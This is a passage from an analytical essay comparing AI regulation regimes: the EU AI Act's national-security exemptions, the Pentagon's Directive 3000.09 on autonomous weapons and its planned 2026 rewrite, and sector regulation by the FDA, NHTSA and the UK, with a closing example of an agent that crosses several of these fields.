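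The Act is harder to apply to a model sold for both civilian and military use. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems and doesn't mention models, whereas the exclusion for scientific research names both. The natural reading is that a company offering a general-purpose model in the EU would still have to document and test it even if armies also use it, while an army's targeting system built on the model would remain outside the Act. The rules for a version trained solely for a defence ministry are less clear. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle these points.

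### Why the Act stops there

The EU has only the powers its member states gave it by treaty. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and the Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market. Legislators also justified the exclusion of defence by citing the special character of national and EU defence policy and the international law that already governs defence.

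The EU's lack of competence in this area limits who may make the rules. It gives little reason to think that one framework could not work, and it wouldn't stop states from agreeing on a treaty like the one Viveros Álvarez proposes. Nor does it fully explain the exemption, which governments seem to want even where the EU treaties don't require it. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, also exempted national security from its 2024 convention on AI, although the European Convention on Human Rights contains no such general exclusion.

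### A list of purposes instead of a measure of risk

One objection to the tiers is that they don't measure danger. The shop's chatbot could cause a customer's death and stay in a low tier, while a harmless system with a listed purpose counts as high-risk unless it qualifies for the exception in Article 6(3).

The model track has a similar gap. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examined ESM3, a model that designs proteins. They judged that it could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, though they call this subjective and note that other researchers doubt such tools add much risk. The smallest version of ESM3 took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the level at which the Commission's guidelines start to regard a model as general-purpose. But those guidelines also look for an ability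 to generate language, and ESM3 generates proteins. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3, even though legislators listed biological sequences among the things to consider when designating a model as a systemic risk.

Defenders of the lists can reply that a provider needs to know its duties before it sells a system, when nobody has yet seen what harm the system does. Legislators also considered risk when they wrote the lists. The Commission reviews Annex III every year, and before adding a use it must weigh factors such as how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect and whether it could be reversed. Consumer and product-safety rules also still apply to the shop, even if its system is in a low tier.

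The reply works fairly well for the shop but less well for ESM3, whose makers fall outside the relevant duties because of how the Commission defines a category. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas.

### Uneven rules for surveillance

The other main criticism is that the Act doesn't cover security agencies' work on national security. Police need a permitted purpose and, as a rule, prior authorisation from a court or independent authority to use live face recognition in public. The Act requires neither when an intelligence agency uses the same software on the same street for national security.

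The Act exempts national security but covers public security, and the line between them is hard to draw. The Court of Justice defines national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including from terrorism. But police also fight terrorism, and their work falls under public security. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou explains in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the Court distinguishes the two by how serious and immediate a threat is. A developer can't know that when it puts a system on sale. Civil society groups fear that governments will stretch the exception to cover areas such as border control.

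Police and border agencies also have lighter duties under the Act. For instance, they register many high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see. *Automating Authority*, a report on AI in policing and border control by the civil liberties group Statewatch, raises concerns about such exemptions.

The Commission says authorities should read the exclusion narrowly. It treats Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, as covered by the Act, and cites the Court's ruling that governments can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security. Vogiatzoglou goes further and argues that the exclusion may conflict with the Court's case law. The case law exempts only purely governmental activity, while Article 2(3) also exempts measures that involve private companies.

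Vogiatzoglou also doubts that many companies will build systems solely for security agencies, because maintaining both a version that complies with the Act and one that doesn't may not be profitable. A company can avoid the extra cost by selling the compliant version to everyone. This argument is weaker for a large defence ministry, whose contracts may well cover the cost of a separate version.

EU data protection law fills part of the gap, because it can still apply when an agency's AI system uses personal data that a private company collected. But according to Verfassungsblog, it doesn't cover systems that process only the data of people outside the EU, which would include much of what a European army collects about a foreign enemy.

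## The case for separate military rules, and Directive 3000.09

The EU left military AI out of the AI Act partly because national security is its member states' responsibility. Supporters of separate military rules would leave military AI out even if the EU had the power to regulate it. They argue that in war, harm can be a system's lawful purpose, an enemy works to defeat the system, and delay can get people killed, and that armed forces already have their own way of assigning blame. The best-known example of separate rules is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it.

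### Why war might need its own rules

A shop can make its chatbot safer by having it refuse more questions. A weapon that does not fire harms nobody directly, but it is useless, and soldiers who rely on it may die. The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest published text of the directive, therefore defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack, including civilian harm beyond what the law of armed conflict allows. Testers therefore have to separate wrongful deaths from intended ones, which a health regulator never has to do.

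The second feature is an enemy with a defence budget and a strong interest in making the AI fail. Customers may try to trick the shop's chatbot into a refund, and criminals may attack the hospital's computers, but neither organisation faces an opponent like that. The directive lists jamming, decoys and enemy infiltration of the supply chain among the causes of failure. Some of what the AI Act requires companies to disclose about high-risk systems would help an enemy defeat a weapon. An enemy also changes tactics quickly. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) point to Ukraine, where forces adapt drones, software and tactics within days. Requiring outside approval for every change could leave soldiers with software that the enemy had already learned to fool.

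Delay also carries risks. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives an example from the war on Iran. After the United States lost an F-15E fighter there on the night of April 2, 2026, it needed 155 aircraft and hundreds of people to rescue the two crew members, which would not have been necessary with a drone. The US government has also argued that autonomy can protect civilians. In a 2018 paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it said that automated functions can let weapons hit military targets "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage".

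Delay kills people in hospitals too, when a regulator holds up a tool that would have caught a heart attack. War differs because the other side gains from the delay, though how much it gains is uncertain. The CSIS paper warns that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine, but elsewhere it says that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, and that Russia has come closest.

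The fourth argument is that armed forces don't need a new system of accountability. Commanders answer for what their units do, and military courts can try them. The directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to use appropriate care and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force). A civilian inspector with the power to switch off a weapon would be outside the chain of command. This seems the weakest of the four arguments, because it doesn't address cases like the school mistaken for a barracks, where nobody may be legally to blame.

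These arguments make a good case for special rules on weapons, but not for exempting armed forces from AI rules altogether. An army chatbot that answers pension queries, for example, does not have to outwit an enemy or attack lawful targets.

### Stricter rules for AI weapons in particular

Some AI researchers want separate rules for nearly the opposite reason. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), they focus on weapons that use modern AI to choose targets or make battlefield decisions. They expect these weapons to create new dangers through unplanned escalation, unreliable behaviour in unfamiliar surroundings and weaker human oversight. They also fear that military work will make AI research less open. They argue that high-level principles can't deal with these dangers because good rules depend on how the models behave,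 so they want AI researchers involved at every stage of regulation.

Their main proposal is a definition based on behaviour, which would separate AI weapons from older autonomous ones. Existing rules put both in one class. Israel's Harpy drone, which could detect and attack enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). A drone whose neural network picks out tanks would meet it too. But an engineer can list the radar signals that should trigger a Harpy, whereas nobody can list every image that a neural network might classify as a tank.

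Defence officials and these researchers could therefore agree on separate rules but disagree on their content. Officials worry that general rules would be too slow and restrictive, while the researchers worry that they would be too vague. Directive 3000.09 gives the researchers part of what they want by adding some duties for weapons that contain AI. But it sorts weapons mainly by what the human operator does, so it has no separate class for AI weapons.

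### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Ash Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the department reissued it in January 2023. It is department policy, so it binds the armed forces and defence agencies, and the department can change it without a vote in Congress. It covers the design, purchase, testing and use of weapons with some autonomy, whether or not they are lethal. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes any system that is not a weapon, so it probably doesn't apply to software that only ranks targets for an officer.

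The directive uses three main terms:

- An autonomous weapon system chooses and attacks targets by itself after someone activates it.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon that operators can stop before it does unacceptable damage.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may find, track and prioritise targets, time its shots and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

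Under the glossary, a specific target group must be a particular set of things, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. An example in Just Security shows how hard this line is to apply in a fight. A brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether an operator still selected the targets, or whether the commander who approved the strike would answer for a drone's mistake.

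The classes also depend on how the department intends to use a weapon, much as the EU AI Act's tiers depend on intended purpose. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone made by the defence company Anduril, as able to carry out a whole mission by itself. In 2023, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision on each attack. Used this way, the drone is semi-autonomous. Commanders may not modify such a weapon, or use it autonomously, without the approval that an autonomous weapon needs. This safeguard depends on people obeying the rule, since the drone can already operate autonomously.

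The table applies the directive's definitions to some simple cases.

| System | Class | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on the aircraft a pilot picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself while the crew watches | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, because it defends a crewed ship against objects |
| The same gun, set to fire at people | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
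| A drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of one model | Autonomous | Yes |
| Software that ranks targets for an officer | Probably not a weapon system | No, the directive doesn't apply |

### Two reviews by senior officials

An autonomous weapon that needs senior review must get approval from three officials before formal development, and again before it is fielded for operational use. The under secretary of defence for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

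The first review is largely about design and plans. The officials verify that:

- the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force
- the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask an operator
- the design and planned use take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets
- the design minimises failures and their consequences, and protects against tampering and cyberattack
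- the developers have plans for realistic testing and for following the department's AI principles
- lawyers have finished a preliminary legal review.

The second review repeats much of the first but requires results. Testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The officials check that trained operators can understand the controls, that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings and input data, and that the full legal review is complete. If the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures later change so much that the approval no longer fits, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

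Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, from sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at equipment
- supervised autonomous weapons that fire at equipment to defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

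The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials who conduct them. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. It does not let the deputy secretary waive the testing rules, and the military services have a separate duty to conduct legal reviews. Previously, the department did not have to disclose its use of the waiver. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the 2026 defence act, now requires the defence secretary to notify Congress.

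### Testing for every weapon the directive covers

The testing rules apply to semi-autonomous weapons and to autonomous ones that are exempt from senior review. Engineers must verify the hardware and software, and testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. They must look for unexpected emergent behaviour and repeatedly test its cyber defences. If the weapon contains AI, they must also test whether engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data.

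After the first operational trials, any further change to a weapon must go through appropriate tests to make sure it hasn't weakened critical safety features. The Congressional Research Service says this includes changes from machine learning, so a weapon that keeps learning would need testing again.

Wood and Hamilton think this is where the directive fits AI worst. A model works better if its makers retrain it on fresh battlefield data, but testing one version can take longer than building the next. Small changes in the training data can also alter a large model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret, so testers can't safely assume that a new version will behave like the old one. Wood and Hamilton don't want to weaken the reviews, because many rules that look unnecessary were written after accidents, some of them fatal. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside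 defence companies so that reviewers can follow a weapon from early in its development. Companies could easily accept this idea because the advisers would give advice only when a company wanted it, but that would also make the idea easy to ignore.

Much of the directive would be familiar to a company that makes hospital software, because the EU AI Act also requires testing, controls that people can understand, monitoring after release and a new assessment after a major change. The Pentagon arrived at similar duties separately, which suggests that they come from the technology more than from the field in which it is used. Unlike the Act, which requires that patients be informed, the directive includes no duty to inform the people the weapons are used against.

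### No ban and no "human in the loop" rule

When the Pentagon released the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, Michael Horowitz, then in charge of its emerging-capabilities policy, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. He added that it doesn't cover science and technology work.

The directive also requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who selects each target or target group. A commander can meet the standard by deciding when, where and how to use a weapon that then picks its own targets. The Congressional Research Service notes that many news reports get this wrong.

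The public knows little about how the reviews have worked. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed one. The exemptions may have covered everything the armed forces wanted to build, in which case the directive had stopped nothing. Or developers may have avoided designs that would have needed two rounds of approval from three senior officials.

The Pentagon has published nothing since then that settles the matter. In June 2026 DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no official statement that it had not. Congress may know more, because the defence secretary must report to its defence committees every year until 2029 on the approval and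 deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It gives the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that, because AI is changing quickly. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's broader policy of speeding up adoption and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while keeping rigorous testing. The memorandum doesn't specify which parts of the directive to change. It also orders new contract terms for AI suppliers.

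The same memorandum does call for a new policy on AI in national security systems that should "maximize consistency" with the rules for the rest of government, "to the extent appropriate". Although the White House wants the military to adopt AI faster, it apparently sees some value in one set of procedures for both.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the timetable in a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth on June 12. According to DefenseScoop, Gallego doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then close their bases or airspace to US forces. He also warned that an enemy might provoke such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in haste, so the argument from the adaptive enemy can also be a reason not to move too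 fast.

The 90 days ended on September 3, 2026. No new text seems to have been published by early December, so it is unclear what the rewrite changes or whether the Pentagon has finished it. On September 23, Wood and Hamilton still described the two-stage review as current policy. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so Congress could learn of a revision before the public does.

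Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganising around autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets the dates for a new headquarters that will unite the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. The Pentagon intends to choose a commander by January 7, 2027 and have the command working at a basic level by October. The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed systems. If the rewritten directive arrives late, many of the decisions it should govern may already be under way.

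### Rival proposals in the 2027 defence bill

Congress could stop the Pentagon from changing the rules on its own by putting them in the annual defence authorisation bill, which sets policy for the armed forces. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 bill on June 10, five days after the president signed the memorandum. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law, so the defence secretary could no longer remove it by reissuing a directive.

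The draft also specifies some of what "human judgment" requires of a weapon's design. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon must give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, trace part of the text to Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona who wanted people to keep authority over lethal force. Most of the text follows a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted.

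The draft contains one outright ban, on using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. It would also set up a repository of weapon failures and near misses. But the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology and would create a command for robotic systems.

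One weakness of the draft is that it relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work against adaptive enemies. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds, and strict testing rules won't achieve much without enough testers.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change". The Senate committee would mainly make the current rules harder to remove, while the House committee would apply them to software they don't cover now.

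Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two bills in mid-October in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to include such rules. The two chambers must agree on one text and could drop either proposal.

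### Whether the rules should reach targeting software

The CSIS paper supports extending the directive to software, for reasons that have little to do with restraint. It starts from the directive's own definition, which depends on whether a system can select and engage targets without further human action, not on what the system is made of. Officials still tend to apply the definition to the object that strikes, such as a drone or a missile. On a modern battlefield, software can combine sensor feeds, assign targets to weapons and decide when to fire. If that software makes the lethal choice, a review of the drone alone doesn't examine how the choice is made. CSIS therefore proposes a definition that covers any "agent", whether inside a munition or in the form of software that commands one.

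Just Security makes a similar point about what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out multi-step operations. The present definitions leave unclear where such agents fall. A drone could count as semi-autonomous because it doesn't select its own target, even when a program selects the target instead of a person.

CSIS is less clear about how far the new definition should go. The proposed wording covers only software that selects and engages targets "without further intervention by a human operator". If people select every target in the Maven Smart System, as the Pentagon says, the wording would leave that system out. But CSIS also claims that the change would bring in any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which would include a program that only recommends targets. In a case like the Minab school strike, if a program put the school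 on a list and an officer approved it, only the broader reading would require a review of the program.

The House committee's proposal is closer to the broader reading, because it would cover target selection and planning even where a person makes the final decision. It would also require more reviews. Planning software changes often, and three senior officials can't examine every update to a program that thousands of staff use daily. The Pentagon would probably need lighter checks for software that only makes recommendations, and would have to decide which changes are large enough for a full review. It would also be writing rules for commercial models that shops and hospitals use.

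## The case for regulation sector by sector

Supporters of sector-by-sector regulation consider it normal for the Pentagon to write its own rules for its use of commercial models that shops and hospitals also use. In their view, a health regulator should check the hospital's ranking tool, consumer law should cover the shop's chatbot, and the defence ministry should be accountable for targeting. Britain largely regulates AI this way, as do the US agencies that oversee medical devices and cars.

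### Why the use may matter more than the model

The best-known argument for this view comes from *AI safety is not a model property*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a harmful web page. The email is ordinary and the model never sees the page, so the model could avoid helping only by refusing to write emails at all. They conclude that most defences, such as email scanners and lists of blocked addresses, belong where the harm happens.

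A tester can measure how often a model puts a list in the wrong order, but whether a 2% error rate is acceptable depends on whether the list contains parcels, patients or targets, who checks it afterwards, and how well people did the job before. Regulators who already work in a field know these things. They also have inspectors, legal powers and long records of what went wrong with earlier products.

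"AI" is a broad category that includes software that spots bleeding on a brain scan, a shop's chatbot and the steering of a drone. A general law has to define it, and the EU AI Act's definition excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Act therefore doesn't apply when a badly written formula gives a patient the wrong dose, even though the same error by an AI system would do the same harm. A health regulator can hold both kinds of software to one standard.

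Narayanan and Kapoor support only part of this case. Their essay is mainly about deliberate misuse, and they think its argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias, the main worries in the hospital. They accept that studying the model itself makes sense when the concern is people relying too heavily on its medical advice. They also propose that anyone who hosts a model should meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, which would apply in every field. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, so blanket statements either way don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives a good reason not to rely on model tests alone, but a weaker reason to have no general rules.

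### Britain's principles without a law

In a 2023 white paper, the British government named five principles for AI (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions), gave them no legal force and asked existing regulators to apply them. The regulators then published strategies describing the AI risks in their sectors, what they would do about them and whether they had the capability to do it. Kieran Laird, of the law firm Gowling WLG, reviewed the first 13 strategies and found that the regulators' approaches varied with the risks they faced, as the government had intended.

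Ministers from both main British parties have suspected that regulating AI sector by sector leaves a gap. The Conservative government said it might consider binding measures for developers of the most capable general-purpose systems. Labour, which took office in 2024, planned binding measures on AI in its first term, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*.

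Labour has not yet introduced a general AI law. The King's Speech of May 13, 2026, which set out the government's bills for the new session of Parliament, contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*). The government is instead adding AI provisions to reforms of particular sectors. One of its bills does apply across sectors. It would create "sandboxes" in which companies can test AI products in real settings under controlled conditions. According to the briefing notes quoted in Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026), these are for sectors where existing rules "currently slow innovation". The bill would therefore loosen sector rules rather than add a duty that applies to all sectors.

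The policy doesn't seem to have changed since. In a House of Lords debate on AI regulation on June 4, the government's speaker praised the AI Security Institute (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The institute tests leading general-purpose models, so even Britain doesn't leave AI entirely to sector regulators, though the institute can't order a company to change anything.

### Medical devices: permission before sale

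The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its intended use is medical. It puts devices in three classes by risk, and the class largely decides what a company must do before selling one. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes three main routes to market:

- 510(k) clearance, mostly for moderate-risk devices: the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, in intended use, technology and test performance.
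- De novo classification, for low-risk or moderate-risk devices that are new in kind.
- Premarket approval, for high-risk devices: the company must supply clinical evidence.

The FDA's public list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of September 4, 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). About three-quarters are for radiology. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96% of the 1,247 devices listed in July 2025 had come through the 510(k) route. This route clears devices based on their similarity to an earlier device, and usually doesn't require a new clinical trial.

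The FDA authorised LumineticsCore, originally called IDx-DR, through the de novo route in 2018. The software examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and indicates whether a family doctor's clinic should refer the patient to an eye specialist. It was the first device the FDA allowed to make such a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. In a trial with 900 patients at 10 clinics, it identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others.

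The FDA could accept an AI system that screens eye photographs for diabetic eye disease and misses roughly one sick patient in eight, because many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination and a clinic can repeat the photographs every year. A general AI authority could measure the same error rate, but it would need doctors and statisticians to decide whether patients were better off, which would duplicate expertise the FDA already has.

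The FDA also has a process for software that changes after sale. Companies must generally make a new submission when they significantly alter a device, a rule that suits hip implants better than models that need retraining. Since 2022, the law has let a company include a predetermined change control plan in its submission, setting out the changes it intends to make and how it will assess each one. For example, a company whose software finds strokes on scans might plan to retrain it on images from another make of scanner and specify the accuracy the new version must reach. The company could release a version that meets that standard without another submission, but it would have to go back to the FDA if it wanted the software to find tumours too.

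For autonomous weapons, a defence ministry could borrow the FDA's method and agree in advance which kinds of retraining need only a test and not another round of senior reviews. That would partly answer Wood and Hamilton's complaint about slow testing.

### What the FDA cannot see

Congress has excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including software for hospital administration and some software that advises professionals. Advisory software is excluded only if the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. A busy nurse probably couldn't do that with the hospital's ranking tool, so the tool may well count as a device. The FDA clearly has no authority over the benefits office's ranking of claims, although the office could use the same model and make similar mistakes.

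The FDA, the regulator that knows most about medical software, has even less control over chatbots that people consult at home. By September 2026 it had authorised no device that uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). MedTech Dive notes that consumer tools are spreading anyway.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. It sets out a risk scale with two axes, how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. It also suggests assessing devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by checks in clinical settings. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the paper proposes to evaluate "the final user-facing device" and not "the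 foundation model standing alone", an approach Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably support.

But the paper also shows why a sector regulator can't ignore the underlying model. Many device makers will build on a model from another company, which may update it at any time. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asks how device makers could detect such updates and suggests that model companies might voluntarily file information about their models for device makers to cite. The EU AI Act already requires makers of general-purpose models to give information to the companies that build on them.

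Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, raises the more basic problem that testers need acceptance criteria, but the FDA's paper doesn't explain how to set them for a device that gives varied answers and may change continuously. The FDA also left open whether it has the legal powers to do what it describes. The comment period closed in October, and Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. Formal rules could be years away.

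### Road vehicles: recall after a fault appears

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has no equivalent of the FDA's permission before sale and relies on finding defects afterwards. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, first issued in 2021, requires named companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving or driver-assistance system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. For vehicles designed to drive themselves, reportable crashes include those in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or the damage passed a set threshold. For driver-assistance systems, which need an attentive driver, property damage alone doesn't make a crash reportable. Companies must report the most severe crashes within five days and the rest monthly.

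If the reports or other evidence suggest a defect, investigators open a preliminary evaluation. They may upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which Claims Journal (2026) describes as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. In March 2026 NHTSA began an engineering analysis of 3.2 million Tesla vehicles because the company's driver-assistance software may fail to detect poor visibility or warn drivers about it. NHTSA can order a recall, but companies usually file one first. A software recall can be an over-the-air update.

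*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) counted 1,493 separate crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which a self-driving system was engaged. That number can't show whether the systems drive better than people, because companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel.

A 2025 recall by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, shows the strengths and limits of this system. On September 22, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing to let children off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's engineers traced the behaviour to an August software release that changed how its cars predicted the movements of other vehicles. The software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus, so the car drove on to get out of its way. Waymo updated its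 fleet between November 5 and 17. In December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

The fix didn't end the problem. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigators. On November 6 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, after finding that most of the reported incidents came after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Phil Koopman,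 a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, asks in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* why anyone should take a company's word that it has fixed a fault. He estimates very roughly that Waymo's record at school buses is ten times worse than human drivers'.

A general AI authority would have found much of NHTSA's Waymo investigation difficult. Investigators had to know what drivers must do at a stopped school bus and how fleets release software. NHTSA could also demand information from Waymo's employees, contractors and consultants. But its crash-reporting order didn't reveal the fault, because passing a bus without hitting anyone isn't a crash. NHTSA learned of it from a news report. The agency may also miss crashes involving privately owned cars with driver assistance, since manufacturers may never hear about a crash unless the owner contacts them.

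State regulators fill some of the gaps. In November 2026 California's vehicle agency barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". The agency acted partly because three cars had driven into closed construction zones, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo had already filed a recall over construction zones in June. Days after the ban it filed two more, over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that these cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

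### An agent that crosses several fields

The FDA and NHTSA both regulate products with a known purpose, but a general-purpose agent, which plans and carries out tasks using tools such as email and a web browser, has no single purpose.

Suppose a woman who has just had surgery gives an AI agent access to her email and bank account. In one session it reads her discharge letter, tells her when to take her medicines, orders a robotaxi for her next appointment, fills in a sick-pay claim and pays a hospital bill.

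| What the agent does | Who has authority | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advises on medicines | The FDA, if the agent's intended use makes it a device | An agent whose maker claims no medical purpose |
| Orders the robotaxi | NHTSA, over the car | How the agent chose the time and place |
| Fills in the claim | The office that pays sick pay | Why the facts are wrong |
| Pays the bill | Financial regulators, over the bank | Why the agent decided to pay |

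Now suppose the agent opens an old version of the letter. The woman takes a medicine her doctors have stopped, and the claim has the wrong dates. The FDA may never hear about the medicine, and the claims office will see an ordinary mistake on a form. Nobody can tell that one fault caused both errors, and no sector rule seems to require the claims office to warn the FDA.

Supporters of sector rules can answer that regulated institutions still check what reaches them. A bank should stop a suspicious payment whether a person or a program sends it, just as an email scanner stops a phishing message whoever wrote it. This works when the agent deals with an institution, but the medical advice goes straight to the woman.

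The FDA has recognized the problem but not solved it. In a discussion paper, it accepts that some agents may fall outside device law while others fall within it, depending on what they do, and it asks whether agents need extra evaluation and oversight. Even a clear answer would apply only to the medical part of the session.

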